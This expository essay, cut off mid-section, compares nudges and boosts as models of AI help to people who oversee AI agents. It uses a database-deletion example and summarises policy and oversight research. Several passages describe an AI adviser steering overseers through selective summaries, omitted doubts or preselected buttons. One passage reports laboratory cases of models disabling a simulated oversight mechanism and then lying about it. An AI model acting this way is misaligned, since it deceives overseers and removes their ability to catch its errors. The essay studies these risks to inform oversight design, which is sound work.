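# Boosts versus nudges as models of AI help to human overseers

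## Nudges, boosts and the people who oversee AI

A nudge arranges a choice so that people tend to pick a particular option, while a boost builds their competence to choose for themselves. The distinction comes from research on public policy, but it applies to any help with a decision, including the help that people who oversee AI systems increasingly get from AI. Suppose an engineer must approve or reject the plans of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent proposes to tidy a company's customer database in twelve steps, and step nine deletes records that have no backup. An AI assistant could nudge the engineer by showing the plan with "approve" already selected, so that one keystroke accepts it. Or it could boost the engineer's competence before the day's reviews begin with a short lesson in spotting unsafe steps, including which commands can't be undone and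 how to check for a backup before running one.

The preselected "approve" is a nudge and the lesson is a boost. If the plan were sound, the difference would hardly matter, because the engineer would probably approve it either way. With this plan, the screen pushes the engineer towards the wrong verdict, while the lesson gives them a fair chance of stopping at step nine. A screen with "reject" preselected might also have saved the records, but it would have taught the engineer nothing. Both screens are examples of steering, which is help that moves an overseer towards a particular verdict, whether or not the overseer understands why. A boost-only rule would forbid steering and let an AI help overseers only by building their competence. Whether such a rule could work depends first on what counts as a nudge and what counts as a boost.

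### Nudges and libertarian paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that shifts people's behavior in a predictable direction without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including the order of the options, the wording, and the default, which is what happens if someone does nothing. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, counts reminders, warnings, GPS devices and default rules as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines.

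Defaults are the clearest example of a nudge. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2015) explains that a choice architect (whoever designs the setting) marks one option as the default and tells people that they will receive it if they make no choice. The paper cites a comparison of two pension plans. When employees were enrolled at a contribution rate of 3% unless they chose otherwise, 28% of them ended up at that rate. When the default was 6%, 49% ended up at 6%. Employees were free to choose another rate in both cases. Thaler and Sunstein attribute the effect of defaults to inertia, a bias towards the status quo, and what they call the "yeah, whatever" heuristic. An engineer reviewing the fortieth AI plan of the day is prone to all three.

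Scholars dispute whether nudges exploit human weakness. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig include the exploitation of cognitive shortcomings in their working definition of nudges. Sunstein disagrees, replying that nudges "take account of" biases and that many of them help people who have no bias at all, as a GPS device does.

Nudging is based on the political idea of libertarian paternalism, which *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) set out five years before the book *Nudge*. The idea is libertarian because people can opt out, and paternalistic because a planner deliberately steers them towards what will improve their welfare. Sunstein (2024) repeats the standard for success, which is that choosers should end up better off "as judged by themselves".

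This assumes that someone else can sometimes make a better choice for a person than that person would. Sunstein and Thaler think this is obviously true, and give the example of a chess novice who loses to an experienced opponent by making poor moves that a few hints would have improved. The argument extends fairly easily to a capable AI giving the hints.

The nudge model carries over less well when it comes to welfare. If an engineer approves a bad plan, most of the harm falls on the company's customers. Sunstein and Thaler use a separate term, libertarian benevolence, for using defaults and framing in the interest of vulnerable third parties, and nudging an overseer is closer to that. Such a nudge should therefore be judged by how many errors get through rather than by how satisfied the overseer is with the decision.

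### Boosts

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed boosts as an alternative for policy makers who had come to equate behavioural policy with nudging. Their paper *Nudging and Boosting* (2017) defines boosts as interventions that "target competences rather than immediate behavior". A boost may work on the mind, for instance by teaching a decision rule, or on the environment, by putting information into a form people can reason with. Its purpose must be clear to the person it helps, who decides whether to use it.

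They compare nudges and boosts on seven dimensions. Those that matter most for overseers are the target, the causal pathway, how long the effect lasts, and the normative side, which covers transparency and cooperation. (The rest concern research traditions, models of the mind and the breadth of each programme's ambitions.)

A nudge is meant to change behaviour, so the preselected "approve" has worked once the engineer approves. The lesson, as a boost, is meant to build a competence, and it has worked if the engineer can now tell a safe step from an unsafe one, whatever they decide.

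A nudge changes the setting and leaves the person's ways of thinking as they were, whereas a boost changes skills, knowledge or tools. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff contrast two approaches to money. Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan that Thaler helped to design, asks employees to commit now to higher pension contributions that start with future pay rises, then relies on inertia to keep them enrolled. A training course for owners of very small businesses instead taught a rule of thumb: keep business and household money in two drawers, and move cash between them only with a written IOU. The course improved the owners' bookkeeping more than standard accounting lessons did. A boost can therefore be as modest as the rule "no deletion without a tested backup", if the engineer learns to apply it.

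Behaviour tends to revert once a nudge is removed, while the effect of a successful long-term boost should persist. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use this difference as a reversibility test to tell the two apart. They allow for exceptions, since a nudge that people encounter every day may create a lasting habit.

The difference between boosts and nudges that bears most directly on AI is transparency. A boost needs the active cooperation of the person it is for, so an engineer can decline the lesson and won't learn it without paying attention. A nudge needs no such consent. It can work unnoticed even in full view because, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out, people may see a default without seeing how it changes their behaviour. Sunstein answers the charge of secrecy with evidence that defaults generally keep their effect even when people know about them. That evidence is reassuring as a defence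 of government policy but less so for oversight, since it suggests that a notice reading "approve is preselected" would do little to protect the engineer from the preselection.

Boosts are not necessarily more effective than nudges. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that which works better in a given case is an empirical question, and that the two can complement each other.

### Short-term boosts, long-term boosts and educative nudges

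Boosts are either short-term, improving performance only while the aid is present, or long-term, leaving a lasting skill. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) gives a medical example of both.

A patient arrives at a clinic with a high fever, chills and skin lesions. Over the past year 10% of walk-in patients had sepsis. Of patients with sepsis, 80% show these symptoms; of patients without it, 10% do. How likely is it that this patient has sepsis? The tempting answer is something near 80%, which ignores how rare sepsis is among the clinic's patients. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the right one:

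P(sepsis | symptoms) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

Few people can do this in their heads. The same problem becomes easy when it is stated in natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms. Of the 90 patients without sepsis, 9 also show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47%.

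If the clinic's software draws this tree of counts for the doctor, that is a short-term boost. Experiments from the 1990s onwards found that changing the format, without any teaching, improved the reasoning of students, patients, doctors and lawyers. But the improvement depends on the display, so the old difficulty returns when the doctor gets a new problem in percentages.

Training the doctor to draw the tree is a long-term boost. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested such training in 2001 with a computer tutorial that taught people to turn probabilities into counts in under two hours. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that the skill showed no drop after 15 weeks. Herzog and Hertwig add that a person with this skill no longer needs a benevolent designer of information, which is a large advantage if the designer is an AI whose benevolence is in doubt.

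The same calculation applies when an automated monitor flags an AI's plan. Suppose the monitor has the same error rates as the sepsis symptoms, flagging 80% of unsafe plans and 10% of safe ones, and that one plan in a hundred is unsafe. Out of 1,000 plans, it flags 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 8 of the 107 flagged plans, or about 7%, are unsafe. An overseer who hears "catches 80% of unsafe plans" and assumes each flagged plan is 80% likely to be unsafe overestimates the risk by a factor of about ten.

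Short-term boosts closely resemble what Sunstein calls educative nudges, which are warnings, reminders and disclosures, such as nutrition labels, that inform a choice. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that the two "largely overlap", since both are local fixes and both require a little motivation and thought, unlike defaults. Sunstein has gone further and written that some of the best nudges are boosts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that a label helps only where somebody has put one, and they want people to cope in settings that no well-meaning designer controls.

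Disclosure can also steer people, even when it is accurate. Herzog and Hertwig describe a 1995 British warning that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. The warning was correct but left out the absolute risk, which had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Whether information works as a boost therefore depends on how it is presented as well as whether it is true.

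Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's seven-dimension comparison covers only non-educative nudges, such as defaults, and long-term boosts. Much of the help an AI could offer an overseer, such as a warning about step nine, a summary of the evidence or a tree of counts, falls between these two types. Critics see such intermediate cases as a reason to doubt that the distinction can support a rule.

### Who overseers are and what they judge

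An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's outputs or actions to catch errors and harmful behaviour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity, which means an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. The paper divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient oversees in real time. A developer who notices accuracy drifting over many cases and retrains the model oversees the system as a whole, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role usually goes to experts in the subject or to people specially trained to detect AI failures.

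Gaube and colleagues note that to intervene well, an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. A boost adds to the overseer's understanding. A nudge leaves the overseer's formal power untouched, so it can satisfy a rule that requires only that a human could have said no. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further and, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The duties for one large class of these systems, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027.

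In AI safety, the material overseers judge is often harder to assess than a medical scan. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 test items to represent this material, including agents' plans that may be unsafe, statements that may be deceptive, and factual claims that need checking. Human verdicts on such material also feed back into training, so an overseer's mistake can both let a bad output through and train the next model to treat that output as good.

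The volume of agents' actions adds to the difficulty. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It recommends set approval points, review in batches, and AI-assisted oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before running commands, and that users approved 97% of the requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. In a controlled test, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers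 were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue.

Anthropic responded by using an automated classifier for routine approvals, so human overseers now have fewer but harder decisions to make. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Scalable oversight and the temptation to steer

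Scalable oversight is the field that tries to make such decisions possible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives its two founding definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The usual answer is to use AI to help people supervise work they cannot easily judge alone. Proposals include AI critics, which point out flaws in another system's work, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The 2026 paper found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

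An AI adviser in this position will often favour a verdict of its own. If it is better at the task than the overseer, it is like the person with the hints in the chess example, and the quickest way to a good result is to get the overseer to accept its verdict. Teaching the overseer takes longer, and the overseer may still disagree. Saying that an AI "believes" it knows better need only mean that its outputs confidently favour one verdict. The AI can steer the overseer towards that verdict, for example by choosing which finding comes first in a summary, which doubts to leave out, and which button is preselected.

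Good intentions would not remove the problem. *The Veto Variable* discusses an experiment on deception in which the model defended the harmlessness its developers had trained into it.

The experimenters designed the situation to elicit this behaviour, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible, not how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes less benign cases, in which models in laboratory tests disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. An adviser can also steer overseers without aiming to. Shi and colleagues warn that strained human evaluation rewards behaviour that "looks good" without being good, and an adviser whose training depends on overseers' approval is open to the same pressure.

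Governments that nudge face checks that an AI adviser may not. Sunstein defends American nudges as transparent, noting that officials have generally adopted them after a long period of public comment, and he asks for independent monitoring of how they work in practice. Outsiders can study the default in a pension plan because it stays the same for years and applies to thousands of people. An AI adviser can write a new summary for each overseer and each proposal they review, and that overseer may be the only person who ever sees it.

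## The case for letting AI only build overseers' competence

The case for a boost-only rule starts from the fact that overseers usually can't tell what the AI helping them was trained to achieve. Herzog and Hertwig give policy makers six questions to ask before nudging, and a yes to any one makes nudging questionable. Are people's goals uncertain? Do goals differ between people, or conflict within one person? Does the nudge have to stay hidden to work? Might the choice architect not be benevolent? Can private companies build harmful choice settings? Is the aim to produce lasting behaviour that carries over to new situations?

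Herzog and Hertwig wrote these questions for public policy. The answer to most of them is yes when the adviser is an AI whose aims nobody has established.

### The checklist applied to an AI adviser

An overseer's job is to catch bad outputs, but the overseer often has to decide what counts as bad. The engineer reviewing the database plan may have to decide whether a tidy database justifies losing some old customer records. The problem is worse when the overseer's verdicts are used in training. Developers collect human judgements partly because they can't write down exactly what they want from a model. If an AI adviser steers those judgements, the next model learns the adviser's preferences as if they were the overseer's.

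Goals also conflict. The engineer wants to catch the dangerous step but also to finish forty reviews before going home. The manager wants the agent's work shipped, and the customers want their records kept. Preselecting "approve" or "reject" favours either speed or caution, while a lesson on backups leaves the trade-off to the engineer.

Defaults, such as a preselected button, mostly keep working when people know about them, but a selective summary has to stay hidden to work. If the AI leaves out a doubt about step nine, the omission stops working once the engineer learns of it. Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that personalisation makes such omissions hard to discover, because people who all receive different nudges have no shared experience to complain about. A general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help them little.

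The question about benevolence counts most against an AI adviser. Developers employ overseers because they don't know whether a system's aims and outputs are good. If they let the same system steer its overseers on the grounds that its aims are good, they assume what the overseers are there to check. A separate adviser raises the same problem unless there is better evidence about its aims than about the first system's.

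Herzog and Hertwig's examples of harmful commercial settings are processed food and social media feeds, which companies engineer to exploit human psychology. The company that sells the agent under review may also supply the AI adviser, and it loses business if reviewers keep stopping its agent. That gives it a motive to steer reviewers toward approval, though it doesn't prove misconduct. Outsiders also have motives to influence the adviser. Koralus notes that agencies already sell services to get their clients mentioned in ChatGPT's answers, and that the incentive to game a central set of criteria grows as more decisions depend on it. If one adviser steered every reviewer, an agent whose training rewards approval would only need to produce plans that satisfied that adviser.

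Lasting effects matter because overseers keep meeting new models that fail in new ways. A preselected "reject" helps only with the plan on the screen, while an engineer who has learned to check for backups can do so for another agent's plans or when the adviser is offline.

However, objections to nudging don't show that boosting would work. Herzog and Hertwig think boosting is unlikely to work unless people have both ability and motivation. Professional overseers are more likely to meet these conditions than the general public, since employers can select them and pay for their training. But most of Anthropic's paid testers let a plainly dangerous command through, so we can't assume that overseers will be motivated. Herzog and Hertwig also recommend a mix of regulation, education, boosts and changes to choice architecture, and don't propose abolishing nudges. A boost-only rule goes further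 than they do, so it needs support from arguments specific to oversight.

### Help that the overseer can refuse

A boost works only if the overseer cooperates, so the overseer can veto it. Herzog and Hertwig connect this to the economist Amartya Sen's view that autonomous people must be able to subject their choices to "reasoned scrutiny". Unlike most nudges, boosts require such scrutiny.

*Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) adds the practical argument that when an intervention bypasses people's agency, its effects may fade, and people may resist it or compensate by behaving worse elsewhere. The paper also criticises the "deficit model" behind nudging, which treats people as poor decision makers who need to be managed. One of its examples is the British government's fear in March 2020 that the public would soon tire of pandemic restrictions. The government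 did not issue its stay-at-home order until 23 March. The delay may have caused tens of thousands of deaths, and people then followed the rules for far longer than officials had expected.

Herzog and Hertwig argue that human judgement has a bad reputation partly because of how psychologists tested it. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, which often gave people repeated trials and feedback, found them to be fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later experiments that found widespread bias mostly used written scenarios with no chance to practise. Many overseers probably work in conditions closer to the later experiments, because they seldom hear whether a plan they approved did any harm. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that they are incompetent, and if it steers them for that reason, it never finds out what they could have learned.

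The autonomy argument is weaker for overseers than for people choosing a pension, because the engineer's decision mostly affects others. The freedom to refuse help still matters, mainly for safety. The engineer has a chance to notice that a lesson is misleading, and can show it to a colleague or test it against the company's records.

But this protection has limits. If an employer makes a course compulsory, the engineer still needs to be free to reject its advice when judging a plan. A false lesson can also do more damage than a bad default, because its effects last. An engineer who has learned that a green icon always means a working backup may carry that belief into every later review.

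The argument is against steering by someone else, so overseers can still steer themselves. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging and class it as a boost, because the person who designs the nudge is also the one it affects. They cite an app called one sec, which makes users wait a few seconds before opening apps they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less often. A boost-only rule would likewise let an engineer set the review screen to pause before accepting any plan that contains a delete command.

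### Why a check needs some independence

The main argument for a boost-only rule in oversight is that an overseer can improve on the AI's verdict only when the AI is wrong, and only by reaching a different verdict. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this argument.

Suppose an AI adviser judges 1,000 plans and gets 950 right. An engineer working alone gets 80% right, both overall and on the plans the AI misjudges. (This is generous to the engineer, since difficult plans tend to be difficult for both.) If the AI steers the engineer, the engineer adopts its verdict on a randomly chosen share *s* of the plans and judges the rest alone. The correction rate is the share of the plans misjudged by the AI that the engineer judges correctly.

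Accuracy = 0.95*s* + 0.80(1 − *s*)

Correction rate = 0.80(1 − *s*)

Without steering, the engineer judges 80% of plans correctly and catches 40 of the AI's 50 errors. If steering leads the engineer to adopt the AI's verdict 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 93.5%, but the engineer catches only 4 of the 50 errors. If a lesson instead raises the engineer's own accuracy to 88% on every kind of plan, overall accuracy is lower than with steering, but the engineer catches 44 of the errors.

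Which result is better depends on what the 50 errors are. If they are minor and scattered at random, the company should probably prefer the higher accuracy. But they may be concentrated where the AI's aims differ from the company's, and those are the errors an overseer is employed to catch. An AI with a hidden aim could give sound advice on the other 950 plans, and its good record would make steering look safe.

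Overseers can't be completely independent of the systems they judge. The engineer depends on the agent for the plan itself and may depend on AI tools to read the logs. But the argument requires that overseers have some way to reach a verdict without relying on the AI's verdict. In lateral reading, which Herzog and Hertwig count as a boost, fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar website and look up what other sources say about it, since its own pages may be misleading. The engineer can similarly query the backup system directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

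A boost can also reduce independence. If an AI teaches the engineer to weigh evidence exactly as it does, the engineer becomes more skilled but also starts to share the AI's blind spots. If the aim is to keep overseers independent, it is therefore better to teach them where the AI goes wrong than to teach them to judge as it does.

In a related argument about whole societies, Koralus claims that science and markets work well because many people judge separately and correct one another. Koralus also holds that their ability to adapt matters more than the results they have reached so far. A hundred engineers who judge for themselves will make different mistakes, and some will notice what others missed. But if one adviser steers them all, they will tend to miss the same things.

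People can also lose their independence over time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which people who let AI do their thinking lose skill and motivation, and then become worse at judging when to trust it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) concludes that AI help can't be judged only by the quality of immediate decisions, since professionals might meanwhile be losing the capacity for independent judgement.

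### Proposals for AI that boosts

Researchers have carried boosting into the design of AI, although none of the proposals below is a rule for overseers.

Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, classifies explanations of AI outputs as closer to nudges or closer to boosts. Suppose a monitor flags the database plan. A local explanation shows what drove that output, such as the delete command in step nine. A concept-based explanation uses an idea people already understand, such as "irreversible action". Franklin places both close to nudges because they supply a little relevant information just when someone has to decide whether to trust the AI.

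A global explanation shows which factors matter across all the monitor's outputs, and might show that delete commands count heavily and backups don't count at all. A counterfactual explanation shows how a different input would have changed the output, for instance that the monitor would have passed the plan if step nine had archived the records. Franklin places both kinds of explanation closer to boosts, because people can learn from them what matters in a field and when the AI is likely to err.

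Franklin's classification is theoretical. Franklin proposes but doesn't report an experiment in which doctors diagnose pneumonia from X-rays with different kinds of AI help, then return two weeks later to work without it. There are also reasons to doubt that the type of explanation determines whether it boosts or nudges. A counterfactual usually concerns one case, and whoever picks it can use it to steer the overseer. A global explanation teaches the overseer the monitor's criteria for an unsafe plan, including any mistakes in them. Franklin acknowledges that explanations can mislead, and cites work in which misleading ones increased experts' trust in an AI. Other researchers have deliberately designed explanations to steer users. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) found that such guidance helped users who followed it.

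Herzog and Franklin's *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence* (2024) treats explainable AI as a means of boosting, as its title indicates. Herzog leads research on boosting at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

Herzog and Hertwig write that machine learning can also serve as a boost by producing rules simple enough for people to apply themselves. One group of researchers used it to write a hospital checklist that predicts a patient will be readmitted within 30 days if at least three of six items apply, such as a stay of eight days or more. The checklist's error rate was 34%, against 33% for a standard statistical model and 37% for an opaque one. Simple rules don't always predict well. A four-question decision tree for spotting failing banks, built from expert insight and statistical analysis, caught 82% of the banks that failed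 in the 2008 crisis but flagged half of those that survived. It still did about as well as a more complicated model.

An AI could follow a boost-only rule by studying thousands of past plans and drafting a checklist for the engineers who review new ones. Before any engineer used the checklist, experts could inspect it and test it on cases the AI hadn't seen. Engineers would benefit from the AI's analysis without receiving its verdict on the plan they were reviewing.

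Koralus proposes an AI that helps people by asking questions. It would work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a topic but lets them reach their own conclusions. The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which no question a person could reasonably be expected to consider would change their judgement. Such an AI might ask the engineer, "Which of these steps could you undo tomorrow?" If the answer changes the engineer's mind, the new judgement is still the engineer's own.

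The weakness is that the AI chooses the questions, and it could ask ten about formatting and none about deletion. Koralus concedes that a sophist can superficially resemble a philosopher, and concludes that the AI must seek the truth, but overseers can't assume that it does. Koralus also wants the questions to come from communities with experience of a subject, and wants users to control which sets their AI uses. This would help overseers, because an independent body would write the questions and the AI would only fit them to the plan.

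Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024), in *AI as Extraherics* (from the Latin for "draw forth"), propose AI that fosters higher-order thinking, such as critical thinking and problem solving, while people do their ordinary work. The AI offers questions or alternative perspectives instead of answers, deliberately adding mental effort of the kind that builds understanding. Yatani and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on AI systems that support such thinking and identified eight strategies, including questioning, debating, simulating a situation, and scaffolding (support that shrinks as the learner improves). The eight also include recommending and nudging, so the framework is broader than a boost-only rule. Yatani and colleagues warn that people may be less willing to use an AI that makes them work harder.

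Like such designs, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) classifies AI help by how people use it, separating uses that replace people's thinking from uses that support it.

### What a boost-only rule would allow

The table's categories come from research on nudging, boosting and explainable AI. Applying them to overseers extends that work, and the last column shows how much published support each classification has.

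| Kind of help | Example for the database plan | Under a boost-only rule | Support in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Reject this plan" | Forbidden, because it pushes towards one answer | Indirect: Sunstein counts GPS devices, which also recommend a course, as nudges |
| Confidence score | "92% likely to be unsafe" | Unclear: the score supports one verdict, but the monitor's record in plain counts would help the engineer reason | Partial: Herzog and Hertwig class natural frequencies as a short-term boost |
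| Ranked options | Three revised plans, with the AI's favourite first | Forbidden, because the order favours one option | Direct: Herzog and Hertwig give list position as a feature that nudges can use |
| Critique | "Step nine deletes records that have no backup" | Unclear: it informs, but the AI chooses which flaws to mention | Partial: Sunstein classes warnings as educative nudges, which overlap with short-term boosts |
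| Raw evidence | The agent's commands and the backup records | Allowed if the engineer decides what to open | None specific to this case |
| Checklist | "Is there a tested backup for every deletion?" | Allowed if the same list applies to every plan | Direct: Herzog and Hertwig class simple checklists as boosts |
| Practice with feedback | Old plans to judge, followed by what happened when they ran | Allowed | Indirect: Herzog and Hertwig class skills training as a long-term boost |
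| Lesson on the AI's typical errors | "This agent often assumes that a backup exists" | Allowed | Indirect: Franklin suggests that counterfactual explanations can teach people when an AI errs |

Most of the permitted help reaches the engineer before a decision or stays the same from one plan to the next, while the forbidden help concerns the plan under review. An AI that prepares a lesson in advance has less opportunity to tailor its influence to one decision, and other people can examine the lesson before the engineer sees it. However, the engineer gets less help with the current plan.

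Critiques are the hardest case, because AI critics are among the main proposals for scalable oversight. A strict rule might forbid the AI to mention step nine, which would be absurd if the deletion were about to run. A more sensible rule would allow a critique if the AI pointed to evidence that the engineer can check, included any evidence that the step is safe, and gave no overall verdict. These conditions are in the spirit of what Herzog and Hertwig call "minimally manipulative" representations, which present risks without favouring a decision. The conditions make it harder for the AI to steer the engineer, but it could still emphasise the wrong flaw.

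Lessons on an AI's typical errors probably fit the independence argument best, since they direct overseers' attention to the cases where they can add something. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites an experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved how well people and AI performed together on a control task. Herzog and Hertwig describe a similar boost against misinformation. Short videos about common manipulation techniques, such as false dichotomies and emotive language, made viewers better at recognising them in controlled experiments and on YouTube. Overseers could take a comparable course on how an AI adviser might steer them, ideally one the adviser did not help write.

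Nobody appears to have published a boost-only protocol for overseers. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, comes fairly close in its measures against over-reliance. It calls for interfaces that discourage default approvals without human review, systems that don't penalise users who reject or question AI suggestions, and training in the limitations of both AI and people. It also recommends that organisations periodically reassess how far their staff rely on AI. But it permits AI suggestions, and leaves organisations to explain when people should question them.

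## The case for letting AI steer overseers

Under a boost-only rule, overseers have to learn, and many of them are tired, hurried and have already reviewed dozens of plans that day. The philosopher Luc Bovens writes, "Nudge takes people as they are. Boost takes people as they might be." Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, object that people's capacity to improve is also part of how they are. But Bovens's contrast shows why someone might want an AI to steer overseers. If overseers are going to miss dangerous steps, steering them toward the right decision may prevent more harm than teaching them. Most of the arguments for this view come from public policy, as do the trials that test it.

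### Some influence is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein argue that choice architecture is "inevitable". A review screen has to list the plan's twelve steps in some order and put one of the two buttons first. Listing the steps in the order the agent would run them puts step nine near the bottom, where a tired engineer may barely look, while sorting them by how hard they are to undo puts it first. Neither order is neutral, so a designer who refuses to steer leaves the direction of influence to chance. Defenders of steering conclude that someone should choose the order that prevents the most harm, and an AI that has processed the whole plan may be well placed to choose it.

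Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that choice architecture is inevitable, but they see this as a reason to build skills, since no government controls how every drug company, doctor and patient group presents health statistics. Similarly, the engineer's company may control the review screen, but the agent wrote the plan and another supplier's software may have produced the logs.

Although some influence is unavoidable, a company doesn't have to let the AI choose it afresh for each plan. The company could use one layout for every plan, preselect neither button and sort the steps by a published rule. The layout would still push engineers somewhat, but always in the same way, so their colleagues could study its effects. Even so, the argument defeats the strictest version of a boost-only rule. If every screen nudges, a ban on all nudging would ban every screen, so supporters of the rule have to say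 which influences they want to exclude.

### Nudges are cheap and undemanding

A designer can change a default in an afternoon, and the change reaches every user at once without requiring them to do anything. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff grant this, and also that boosts often take time, effort and motivation from both the teacher and the learner. A company could preselect "hold for a second look" for all its reviewers tonight, while a training course might take weeks to reach them.

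The preference for nudges also has a theoretical basis. On the "dual-system" view associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people think in two ways, one fast and automatic (System 1) and the other slow and effortful (System 2). System 1 produces systematic errors, and System 2 is often too sluggish to correct them. On this view, training people to avoid these errors looks unpromising, especially since experienced people in medicine, business and politics also make them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that other research describes experts better. Studies of firefighters, nurses and pilots found that they often recognise a familiar pattern and act well on it without comparing options.

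More information can also make a choice harder. RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025) summarises three experiments by Pengcheng Liu and colleagues on how people choose milk. Adding more attributes and more similar options made the choice feel harder and caused negative emotions, while nudges that supplied information seemed to ease the overload. Similarly, an engineer with complete logs and no guidance could be worse off than one whose screen highlights step nine.

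But boosts don't have to take long. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite some that take a few minutes and others that take a few hours. They add that people are probably most motivated to learn a skill just after they have needed it, so a short lesson on backups might work best right after a near miss. An AI could write that lesson in seconds, which would save the teacher most of the work, but the engineer would still need just as long to learn it.

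An inexpensive nudge can also change the behaviour it targets without achieving its purpose. Automatic enrolment puts more people in a pension plan but, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out, doesn't necessarily increase how much they contribute. A screen that makes the engineer open all twelve steps before approving could have the same defect, because the engineer could open the steps without reading them.

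### When the AI is usually right

If the AI is right more often than the overseer, following it reduces errors. In the invented example from the case for boosts, the AI misjudged 50 of 1,000 plans, and an engineer working alone misjudged 200. An engineer who always adopted the AI's verdict would make 150 fewer mistakes. The objection was that the AI's 50 errors might be the ones that matter most, but a defender of steering can ask how much more they would have to matter to outweigh the reduction in mistakes.

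Suppose a mistake on one of those 50 plans costs *k* times as much as a mistake on any of the other 950. Full steering lets all 50 errors through, at a cost of 50*k*. The engineer alone gets 10 of the 50 wrong and 190 of the 950, at a cost of 10*k* + 190. Steering is cheaper if

50*k* < 10*k* + 190, which means *k* < 4.75

So steering is better unless mistakes on the plans that the AI misjudges do nearly five times as much harm as mistakes on the rest. If the AI misjudged only 10 plans and the engineer got no better, that threshold would rise to almost 25 times. The case for steering therefore gets stronger as the AI's judgment improves relative to its overseers'.

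A boost lowers the threshold. After the lesson raises the engineer's accuracy to 88%, steering is better only if *k* is below about 2.6. The larger problem is that nobody knows *k*. It is probably close to 1 if the AI's errors are ordinary slips, in which case the engineer should usually follow the AI, but it could be in the hundreds if the AI has a hidden aim.

Bovens also argues that knowledge can lead people away from a good outcome. For instance, fewer women might attend breast cancer screening after seeing an infographic that puts numbers on its benefits. Similarly, an engineer overseeing an AI who learns that only 7% of flagged plans are unsafe might start to ignore the flags. Hertwig and colleagues answer that the infographic is incomplete, because it omits false positives and the harm they do, and that people need all the relevant figures to weigh a decision. The engineer would also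 need to know how much harm an unsafe plan could do if it were let through, which is a good reason to check flags even though most are wrong.

### Trials that compare nudges with boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff never claimed that boosts change behaviour more than nudges do, and few trials have compared the two directly.

The trial closest to oversight took place in a Dutch hospital in 2019, where nurses had to follow a safety protocol under time pressure. Van Roekel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, put up nudge posters in one ward, boost posters in another and none in a third. The nudge posters carried the slogan "in good hands" and presented hand cleaning as a moment of care for the patient. The boost posters gave infection risks as plain counts, such as one in twenty patients catching an infection in hospital. An observer followed nurses and recorded whether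 they cleaned their hands on 348 occasions when the protocol required it. The compliance rates below are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

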